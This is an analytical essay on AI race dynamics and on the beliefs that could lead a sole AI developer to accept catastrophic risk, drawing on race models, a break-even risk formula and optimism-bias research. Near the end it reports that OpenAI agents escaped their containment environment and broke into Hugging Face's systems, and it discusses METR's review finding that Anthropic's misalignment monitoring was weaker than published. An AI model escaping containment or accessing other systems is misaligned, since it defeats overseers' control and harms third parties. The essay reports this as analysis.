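# Beliefs that make AI catastrophe look less costly to the people who decide

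## Why a developer without rivals is expected to weigh catastrophe fully

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist or that developers are building at a given time. Several companies compete to build it, most of them in the United States and China, and some aim at superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies kept building frontier AI, and the usual explanation is that a company that slows down will fall behind competitors that don't.

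That explanation suggests a remedy: merge the work into one project. A sole developer (one company, state or joint international project that builds frontier AI with no rival close behind) could take as long over safety as it liked. It would also seem to have every reason to, since a total catastrophe (one that kills everyone) would kill its own leaders. Economists say people internalise a cost when they bear it themselves and so count it when deciding. Those who favour a merged project often assume a sole developer internalises catastrophe in this sense.

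A developer without rivals may have to decide whether to take a step, such as training a much more capable system, that could bring great benefits or kill everyone. If its leaders decline, nobody else will take the step for years, so they cannot tell themselves that someone worse would do it anyway. The assumption that they will choose well rests largely on an account of why developers with rivals choose badly.

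### What a race does to caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the best-known version of that account. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

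A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if disaster strikes, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as disaster. μ sets how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, and a little corner-cutting can decide the race.

Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. All the teams then face the same problem, so they settle on the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team now shaves its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting another team win, is worth s × e: the winner's AI works with probability s, and e is the difference between owning that success and watching a rival own it. The gain from the cut is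 therefore εse/μ. Against this, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by ε, a loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting while the gain exceeds the loss, and stop where the two are equal:

s = μ / (en)

(If μ is at least as large as en, nobody cuts at all and s = 1.)

With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. At s = 0.9, lowering safety by 0.01 gains a team 0.009 and loses it 0.002, so the team lowers it. The gain and loss are equal, at 0.002 each, only when s falls to 0.2. Each team then expects a payoff of 0.04, compared with 0.2 if they had all kept to total safety. Halving the enmity brings the risk down to 60%, and cutting the number of teams from five to two brings it down to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number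 of teams. The exception they found is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams then lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

The formula applies only to two or more teams. A team with no rivals chooses full safety (s = 1), because cutting safety would make disaster more likely without helping it overtake anyone. A long lead has nearly the same effect as having no rival. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 1 gives full safety.

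The result that a sole developer would be careful depends partly on the model's assumptions. The model sets the value of disaster at 0 for every team, and no team can believe otherwise. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which reuses the model, notes in passing that equal zeros amount to assuming that disaster affects all the firms equally. It adds that the disaster need not be extinction and could be one that led to a complete ban on the technology. The teams also know the true odds, since s is both the safety level they choose and the chance of success. And they can always choose total safety by going slower, which a team without rivals does not mind. A real project may face a risk that no amount of care removes, and then it has to decide whether to accept it. The model doesn't cover that decision because it gives teams no option of stopping.

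### Racing at a loss

In two models from 2026, the prize may not be worth the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental tasks as well as people can. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

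Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, isolates the same mechanism in a race between two sides. Suppose, with made-up figures, that deploying an AI costs 10 and the AI has a 50% chance of working. If it works, the side that deployed it wins a prize worth 100 and the other side gets nothing. If it fails, it causes a catastrophe in which each side loses 200. Deploying first is then worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, while letting the rival deploy an equally risky AI first is worth −100, so deploying is better by 40. If the loss from catastrophe were 2,000 instead of 200, deploying would still be better by 40, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same whichever side deploys. Tan calls the range in which a side deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

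A sole developer in this setting has more reason to be cautious than one in a race. If monitoring confirms that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, Tan argues, the leader can compare deploying with not deploying at all, so the loss from catastrophe counts in its decision again. In the example, a side in a race deploys for any prize above 20, whereas a side with a secure lead deploys only for a prize above 220. A planner acting for both sides would require a prize above 420, because it counts the loss twice, once for each side. For prizes between 220 and 420, the sole developer therefore deploys when the planner would not, even though it counts its own loss in full. Tan's model also gives both sides the same loss from catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that this is a simplification, since some actors may be more exposed than others in practice.

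### Whether the race is a trap

The argument so far assumes that if one side holds back, its rival will keep building. The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither build. In a stag hunt, named after a story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

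The essay's payoffs are simple. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A side that builds a superintelligence first and keeps control of it gets W, and the loser gets −W. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability p, both sides suffer doom. Call the doom payoff −kW, so that k measures how many times worse doom is than winning is good. A side whose rival has paused then faces a plain choice. Pausing too gives it 0. Building gives it W with probability 1 − p and −kW with probability p, which beats 0 only if

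p < 1 / (1 + k)

The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, and a treaty not to build could hold if each side could verify that the other was complying. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, even though much of the public argument is about that.

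RAND, an American research organisation, published a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon with a similar result. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's own model seems to contradict this, but it starts with the race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. Which result applies depends on whether stopping would lead the rival to stop. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, goes further in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer.

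A side whose rival has reliably paused is in the same position as a developer with no rival, so 1/(1 + k) is also the highest risk at which a sole developer would go ahead. That threshold depends entirely on k, which is a matter of opinion. The essay offers nine and ninety-nine as plausible values. A commenter pointed out that someone hoping to escape ageing might value winning far more, which would lower k and raise the acceptable risk.

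Taking rivals away removes one strong reason for recklessness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable, and a sole developer's officials would not have that excuse. It is less certain that merging projects would produce a sole developer. Davidson and Hadshar, who analysed proposals to combine the West's AGI projects into one, expect less racing among Western companies, but think teams inside the project might race each other and China might speed up in response. They think racing does the most damage between human-level AI and superintelligence, when a pause would be most valuable and hardest to make. They tentatively oppose merging, mostly because it would concentrate so much power.

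### The claim that developers already bear the cost

Some people think this restraint already operates, whether or not a developer has rivals. Matthew Barnett stated this view most clearly, in a May 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The day before, Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, had described a coordination problem in which developers may privately think the race is mad but none wants to hold back alone. Barnett denied that there was such a problem.

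Barnett argued that an AI company would suffer from extinction along with everyone else, unlike a factory that dumps its waste in a river and harms only the people downstream. An unsafe system that destroyed the world would kill the company's engineers and investors and wipe out billions of dollars of AI companies' equity. The main benefits of AI, higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would also spread well beyond the first company to succeed. Barnett drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner stops developing AI when the added risk of extinction outweighs the added growth, and thought the companies were in a fairly similar position. In Barnett's words, "each lab’s private calculus already contains a big slice of the social calculus". On this view, the companies seem to be racing because they estimate the risks and benefits differently from their critics.

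The person who replied to Barnett agreed that the leaders would die with everyone else, but argued that rivalry stops this from restraining them. A company that already faces danger from its competitors counts only the danger it adds, and a lead of a few months can decide whether it makes large profits or goes bankrupt. So each company adds a little risk, and the next treats the new total as its baseline and adds a little more. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, had made a related point in Sharpe's thread the day before. He said that a tighter international race leaves less slack for work on alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Barnett conceded that competition speeds up development and doubted only that the resulting pace is much faster than society should want.

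Neither side of this exchange gives much reason to worry about a sole developer. If Barnett is right, fear of death restrains developers even in a race. On the opposing view, most leaders who expect to build AGI or superintelligence would want a year or two for safety testing near the end, but competition denies them that time. Both arguments therefore support the strongest form of the assumption, that leaders without competitors would face the whole risk, including their own deaths, and have time to act on it.

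An older objection is that anyone who risks extinction for private gain will take more risk than is good for society, even without rivals, because most of the harm falls on other people. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Grace, treats this separately from the coordination problem. In one of its examples, a person is deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet. They think there is a 1% chance that the model is the dangerous one, and they value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career. Deploying therefore carries an expected loss to them of less than a tenth of a career, while calling off the project would do their career great harm, so they deploy.

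The same reasoning applies to timing. Suppose the benefits of launching a powerful AI grow steadily while the risk falls. An organisation will launch once its own expected benefit exceeds its own expected loss. Because it would bear only a very small share of the loss from extinction, it will launch much sooner than it should.

The objection is sound but incomplete, because bearing a small share of the harm does not by itself make anyone reckless. A leader who would lose forty years of life in a catastrophe bears about one eight-billionth of the world's loss. If the same leader would also receive one eight-billionth of the benefits, the leader will accept exactly the risk that the average person would. A leader whose share of the benefits is larger than their share of the harm will accept more. Grace's employee with a career at stake is in this position, and so is the winner in Tan's model,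 who keeps the prize while both sides bear the harm. (Whether to count people not yet born is a separate question, which also arises in Jones's model.) Barnett's case therefore depends on the benefits being spread about as widely as the danger.

### The break-even calculation

A short calculation makes it possible to test how much each belief matters. A decision-maker puts a value on three outcomes, measured in years of their own present life: S for stopping, G for success and D for catastrophe. (These capitals have nothing to do with the s of the race model.) They also have a perceived risk, the probability of catastrophe that they believe in, which may differ from the true one. Call it p. Going ahead is worth G with probability 1 − p and D with probability p, so it looks better than stopping when

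(1 − p)G + pD > S

Solving for p gives the break-even risk B, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still looks better to this person:

B = (G − S) / (G − D)

The formula divides what success would add to the life the person already expects by the whole distance between the best outcome and the worst. When S is 0, it becomes the stag-hunt threshold, as expected, since both describe someone with no rival to fear. The formula applies to people who judge a gamble by its average result. Real people often don't, and someone who dreads the worst case would stop at a lower risk than B.

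In the base case, a leader has forty good years ahead if the project stops, so S = 40. Success is worth G = 44, either as four more years or as forty years that are each a tenth better. Catastrophe means death, so D = 0. The highest risk the leader will accept is then B = 4/44, or 9.1%, because they stand to lose ten times as much as they could gain. Suppose the true risk is 20% and the leader knows it. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 44 = 35.2 years, which is less than the 40 from stopping, so the leader stops. These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured S, G or D for the people who run AI companies, and 20% is a round number within the range that people in the field argue over.

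Each belief that could undo this restraint changes one term of the calculation. The table gives the value each term would have to reach before the leader went ahead, if the other terms stayed the same and the true risk remained 20%.

| Belief | Term it changes | Base case | Leader goes ahead when it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about the odds | perceived risk | 20% | below 9.1% |
| Confidence in control | perceived risk | 20% | below 9.1% |
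| Expecting to survive personally | D | 0 | above 24 |
| Accepting that AI may replace humanity | D | 0 | above 24 |
| Hopes of a much longer life | G | 44 | above 50 |

Optimism and confidence in control lower the perceived risk but leave B unchanged. A leader who puts the risk at 5% goes ahead, expecting 41.8 years rather than the 40 from stopping. The other beliefs raise B. Someone who expects to survive the catastrophe has a higher D because they no longer count it as the loss of everything. Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, also raises D, because the person sees value in what would come afterwards. If D reached 40, catastrophe would be no worse than stopping, and the leader would accept any risk short of certainty. Life extension raises G, the value of success. Adding six years to G is enough to reverse the decision in the base case,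 and people who hope that AI will cure ageing hope for far more than that. Leaders may hold several of these beliefs together, in which case each can be weaker than the table suggests and still change the decision.

### Error, advantage and values

In the base case, the leader makes the same choice as an ordinary member of the public who has the same forty years ahead and expects the same modest gain. There are three different reasons a leader might go ahead when the public would stop.

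One such belief is a factual error, where the leader believes the risk is 5% when it is 20%. This leader unknowingly gives up 4.8 years on average, which is a loss by their own standards, and so has a selfish reason to want better evidence. Independent testing or frank advice from a sceptic might change the decision.

Another is a private advantage, such as a shelter that really would keep the leader alive, first access to a scarce treatment, or control over the wealth that the project creates. This leader may have every fact right, and more evidence will not change the decision. Changing who gets the benefits could help. One such remedy is the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues study, under which firms promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for the sake of equity, and in the race model it also leads firms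 to take more care. It would also reduce what a sole developer's owners stand to gain.

The last is a value that other people do not share. A leader might know the true risk, expect no special treatment, and still go ahead because they think a future that belongs to AI would be good. Neither test results nor profit-sharing would change that view, because the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. The practical question is then who has the right to decide that for everyone.

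Real cases can be hard to classify as error or private advantage. Expecting to survive a catastrophe in a shelter is an error if the shelter would fail, but a private advantage if it would hold. Barnett described the gap between AI companies and their critics as a dispute over facts and forecasts, which would mean one side or the other is mistaken. But one of the two differences Barnett named is how much economic growth matters, which forecasts can't settle.

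## Optimism about how likely catastrophe is

Optimism bias is a tendency to judge bad outcomes less likely, or good ones more likely, than the evidence warrants. A leader with this bias can fear death as much as anyone and still go ahead with dangerous AI development because they underestimate the risk.

To go ahead in the base case, a leader has to underestimate a 20% risk by more than half, putting it below 9.1%. A smaller error is enough when the true risk is closer to the break-even risk. If the true risk is 10%, a leader who guesses 9% goes ahead, but if it is 50%, the leader would have to underestimate it more than fivefold. The mistake also loses fewer years when the true risk is closer to break-even. Going ahead at a true risk of 10% is worth 0.9 × 44 = 39.6 years, 0.4 less than stopping, while at 50% it is worth 22 years, 18 less than stopping.

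A leader who hopes for more from success will go ahead with less optimism about the risk. If success is worth 48 years instead of 44, the break-even risk rises to 8/48, or 16.7%, so a leader who mistakes a 20% risk for a 16% one will go ahead.

### Experiments on ordinary people

The psychologist Neil Weinstein started this line of research with *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. The events included owning a home, living past 80, getting lung cancer and having a heart attack before 40. On average, the students rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. These ratings could not all be right, because students' chances cannot, on average, be better than their classmates'.

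Other researchers have found the same pattern many times. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, records a 2020 replication of one of Weinstein's later experiments. The replication found the same effect, but weaker, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) proposed that people stay too optimistic, despite regular evidence against their expectations, because they learn less from bad news than from good. The researchers asked 19 people in a brain scanner to estimate their own chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each answer, the participant saw how often the event happens to similar people. In a second session, the participants estimated all 80 again.

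Someone who had put their risk of cancer at 40% and learned that the average was 30% might come down to 31%. Someone who had said 10% and learned the same average might go up only to 14%. Across the group, estimates moved by about 0.72 points for each point of error when the news was good and by 0.33 when it was bad. This slope was steeper for good news in all 19 participants, and the average change was larger for good news in 15 of them. Participants remembered good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

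These weights let us estimate how far such a habit could mislead a leader. Suppose the true risk is 20% and the leader receives a long run of reports that alternate between 10% and 30%. A leader who gave both kinds equal weight would believe 20% on average. With the weights from the experiment, the leader's belief eventually alternates between about 12% after a good report and 18% after a bad one. The average is 15%, well below the true risk but still too high for the leader to go ahead.

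The problem gets worse when the reports vary more. If they alternate between 5% and 35%, the belief swings between 8.4% and 17%, and a leader who happens to decide just after a 5% report goes ahead. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these weights in people who run AI companies, but estimates of AI risk do vary at least this much.

### Whether the bias is real

Psychologists including Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn have argued for more than a decade that much of this evidence comes from faulty measurement. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note* (2011), Harris and Hahn showed that unbiased people would produce Weinstein's pattern. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), Harris, de Molière and colleagues used the example of lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get, to explain the main reason.

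Imagine people who know their own future and rate their risk against the average person's, from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). The 6% who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94% know that they are safer than average and circle, say, −1. The group's average is then

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would read this as optimism, although everyone has answered correctly. The answers would balance only if the unlucky few circled a number above 15, but the scale stops at 3. Small samples add to the apparent optimism because they tend to contain too few of the unlucky minority. People also overestimate how common rare events are, so someone who knows that their own risk is low will place themselves too far below the average person.

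This explanation can be tested, since it implies that an event's rarity should matter more than its desirability. Kruger and Burrus had already found something close to this in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*. They asked 50 students to compare their chances of experiencing 28 events with the average classmate's, on a seven-point scale. Half the events were desirable and half were rare. The students rated themselves 0.45 points more likely than average to experience common events and 1.06 points less likely to experience rare ones. The pattern held for both pleasant and unpleasant events, and desirability made a much smaller difference.

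When the students estimated their own chances and the average classmate's separately, they still favoured themselves somewhat on both good and bad events, whether rare or common. Harris and colleagues looked for this leftover optimism in five studies that controlled for the statistical problems, and found none. In two of the five, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones, the opposite of what optimism would produce.

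The same critics then argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016) that rational people would also seem to neglect bad news in the belief-updating experiments. Suppose a woman believes that 30% of people get a certain disease and puts her own risk at 20%, because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the true rate is 25%. Since the disease is rarer than she thought, she should lower her own estimate, to about 16% by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. But the experimenters compare her 20% with the 25%, conclude that she has received bad news, and record her sensible revision as a move in the wrong direction. Most people think they are at less risk than average, so this error mainly affects the trials that count as bad news.

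*How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk and Population* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) had already tested for this problem. The study asked 32 people to estimate both their own risk and the population's, and classified news as good or bad by comparing it with each participant's estimate for the population. People still revised their estimates of their own risk more after good news. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017), a direct reply to Shah and colleagues, reported the asymmetry for pleasant events too, which the critics' account does not predict. But healthy participants in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* showed the asymmetry only for negative events.

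Random variation in people's answers may also contribute. In an experiment in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, 15 people estimated the same kinds of risk twice, half an hour apart, without seeing any statistics in between. Their answers still appeared to shift more towards "good news", though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061).

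The latest exchange concerns events that nobody hopes for or fears. If people respond unevenly to news about whether they will buy laundry detergent in the next two weeks, for example, wishful thinking cannot be the cause. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) reported this uneven updating in *Optimism where there is none*, across three studies with 300 people in total. They also complained that results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways that nobody could interpret.

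Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, replied that the critics had run a fourth experiment, with 200 people, and left it out of their combined results. With it included, the effect was no longer significant under three of four methods of analysis, though only narrowly (p-values of 0.06 and 0.07). They also objected that the true rates in the critics' studies averaged about 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, which leaves more room to guess too high than too low. In their own study of 100 people, the standard analyses showed no asymmetry, but of the three other methods they tried on the same data, two showed significantly more updating upwards and one showed significantly more updating downwards. These results are good evidence against a consistent bias for neutral events, but they also support the critics' complaint about methods.

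A natural experiment supports the view that the tendency to give good news more weight than bad is real and not produced by a flaw in the scoring. eLife's *Positive outlooks* describes a French study that ran the updating task before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. People gave good news more weight before and after the pandemic but weighed good and bad news about equally during it. A scoring flaw should have had a similar effect in all three periods. However, the groups had only about 30 people each, and most participants took part only once.

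The two sides still disagree. Weinstein's method cannot distinguish optimism from results that the arithmetic alone would produce. The updating asymmetry has better support, at least for people's own risks, but its size depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The true effect is probably smaller than the weights of 0.72 and 0.33 suggest.

### A danger that everyone shares

Most of this research concerns people who think they are safer than others. A student can believe that lung cancer is common and still expect to avoid it. But a total catastrophe would kill everyone, so a leader's risk of dying in one is the same as everybody else's. Optimism would therefore weaken a leader's restraint only if the leader underestimated the absolute risk, and there is much less evidence that people do this.

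People can overestimate a danger and still think they are safer than others. In *Optimism following a tornado disaster*, Suls, Rose and colleagues questioned people after a tornado. Respondents thought their own risk was lower than their peers', which made them optimists by Weinstein's measure. But they also put their chance of injury in a future tornado at 10% to 12%, when storm experts put it at about 1%. A decision-maker who exaggerated the danger tenfold would be too cautious.

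Garrett and Sharot found something similar in a 2014 experiment. Compared with the true population rates, participants overestimated their own risk for 37 events on average and underestimated it for 39. They overestimated the population's risk much more often than they underestimated it, and this was the main reason they believed they were safer than average.

That experiment also tested whether people are slower to accept bad news than good news about the population as a whole, which is closer to what a leader would have to do. Garrett and Sharot found no such asymmetry once they allowed for participants having received more good news than bad, and for similar differences. Participants received more good news because they had overestimated the population's risk more often than they had underestimated it. Before these adjustments, they had seemed slower to accept bad news.

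The parallel with AI is imperfect because a burglary rate is an impersonal statistic, whereas the probability of total catastrophe is both a risk to the whole population and the leader's own chance of dying. Nobody has tested whether people are optimistic or pessimistic about a probability of this kind.

Optimism can still come from comparing projects instead of victims. A leader may believe that AI is very dangerous in general but that their own project is much safer than the others. A sole developer would be deciding about its own project, so this belief would lower the perceived risk that matters to its decision.

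### People who run things

Entrepreneurs tend to rate their own chances above those of similar businesses. In 1988 Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% rated their own chance of success at 7 out of 10 or better, and a third rated it at 10 out of 10. Only 39% rated the chances of any business like theirs at 7 or better. About half of new American firms close within five years, so overestimating one's own chances must be common among entrepreneurs. This may be partly because optimists are more likely to start companies.

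A new owner may give a confident survey answer to avoid sounding doubtful, since the answer has no consequences for them. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate therefore looked at what chief executives do with their own money. An executive's salary and reputation already depend on one company, so a cautious one should cash in stock options soon after they become very valuable and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they waited until the options were about to expire. In a 2008 study of large American firms, they found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. Investors also reacted worse to these acquisitions: the buyer's shares fell by about 0.9% around the announcement, compared with 0.1% for other chief executives.

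In earlier work, Malmendier and Tate tested whether the executives who held on knew something that investors did not. They found that on average the executives gained nothing by waiting, compared with cashing in and buying a broad share index. These executives misjudged the odds even with a great deal of their own money at stake. The case for a sole developer assumes that leaders who would share in the loss will take it into account, but they may still misjudge its probability.

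The best-known example of managers underestimating a catastrophic risk comes from the American space agency NASA. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, reported in an appendix to its report that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

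Feynman also described how managers treated warning signs as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In one case it had burned a third of the way to the depth at which a seal would fail, and managers called this a safety factor of three. The seals were not supposed to burn at all, so the erosion meant that nobody fully understood what was happening to them, yet managers saw each flight that survived as a reason to think the next one was safer.

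An underestimate by a factor of 2.2 is enough to overturn the base case, so an underestimate by a factor of a thousand would easily do so. But Feynman was unsure whether the managers believed their own figure. They might have given it to reassure the government and protect their funding, or they might have been sincere and badly out of touch with their engineers. The managers were also not going to be on board, so the case does not show how people judge a risk to their own lives.

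### What AI leaders say about the odds

Several leaders of AI companies quote large probabilities of catastrophe, so they don't share the optimism of NASA's managers, who quoted tiny ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Earlier that year Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20%. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefer not to give a figure, but both have said that the risk is not zero.

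Senior researchers at the companies have been at least as blunt. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

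Outside experts have generally given lower figures. In late 2023, Grace and other researchers at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, within 100 years. The mean was higher, about 14%, because a minority gave very high figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The survey and the tournament both predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, and participants might answer differently now.

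| Who | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Musk | early 2025 | annihilation | 20% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | above 10% |
| AI researchers (median) | late 2023 | extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% |
| AI specialists in the tournament (median) | 2022 | extinction by 2100 | 3% |
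| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

Every estimate from inside the companies is above 9.1%, the probability of catastrophe at which the base-case leader stops, and every median from outside is below it. If the outside experts are right, the leaders in the table overestimate the risk. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that people build dangerous AI because they think the danger is negligible. But these leaders are a selected group, because one who considers the risk trivial has little reason to discuss it. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction, though the heads of other companies did.

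The figures are also rough. One version of the AI Impacts question asked only about catastrophes that follow from losing control of AI, and the median answer was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one, so the wording alone must have doubled the answer from 5%. That difference is enough to change the decision in the base case from going ahead to stopping.

Nobody knows the true risk, so even a high estimate could still be too low. If the real probability of disaster were 60%, Amodei's 25% would be a serious underestimate. Amodei's phrase also covers outcomes that many people would survive, so his estimate is hard to compare with Hubinger's.

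More importantly, these estimates are for AI as a whole, and a single developer would need an estimate for its own next step. Someone can consistently believe that AI has a 25% chance of ending badly and that their own careful project has a 3% chance. The business owners in Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg's survey thought similarly. A leader might also believe this because they are confident they can control the technology, or because the project really is safer. We can't tell from the published estimates which of these explanations applies.

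Some critics doubt that the statements mean much. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, said technology companies have a long history of announcing one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A frightening number can also be good publicity, because it makes the product sound extremely powerful. Hubinger's and Pachocki's remarks are harder to dismiss as publicity, because both men were in effect admitting that their own companies are not ready.

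If the leaders mean what they say, one who puts the risk at 25%, expects to live another forty years and has no rivals should go ahead only if success is worth more than 53 years of life (40/0.75), a third more than they already expect. Going ahead would then need an explanation other than optimism, such as hope of a much longer life. Competition is another possible explanation at present. In the same week as Hubinger's remark, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because China would not. As long as leaders can give that reason, their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do without rivals.

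A company's assessment of the risk from its own systems is better evidence, and outsiders have checked one recent assessment. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a review of this claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

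Anthropic's claim covered existing models, so it does not contradict Amodei's 25%, which is about the future. The reason for the reassurance is more worrying. If the models are safe mostly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, their record is weak evidence that more capable successors will be safe, just as the shuttle's early flights were weak evidence that the next launch would be safe. Examples left out of the public version of the report also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

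AI companies do not always treat a near miss as proof of safety. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, whereas NASA had kept flying the space shuttle despite eroded seals.

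## Confidence in keeping the technology under control

Leaders can be confident in their control over AI without being optimistic about the technology itself. They may think it is dangerous and still go ahead because they expect their own team to notice trouble and stop in time. When people overestimate their influence over an outcome, psychologists call it an illusion of control.

The two beliefs affect the perceived risk separately. Let h be the probability that the project produces a dangerous system, and c the probability that the team notices and stops in time. The risk of catastrophe is then

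p = h(1 − c)

If the chance that a dangerous system appears (h) is 40% and the chance that the team catches it (c) is 50%, the risk is 20%, as in the base case. A leader who accepts the 40% but puts c at 80% estimates the risk at 8% and goes ahead. With h at 40%, any c above 77% is enough for the leader to go ahead. Even a leader who is certain that a dangerous system will appear goes ahead if they expect to catch it more than ten times in eleven. It is therefore hard to predict from a leader's warnings about AI whether they would stop.

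### Lottery tickets and mouse clicks

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in 1975. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her best-known experiment, in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Twenty-seven workers chose their own ticket and 26 were given one. Just before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67 on average and the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

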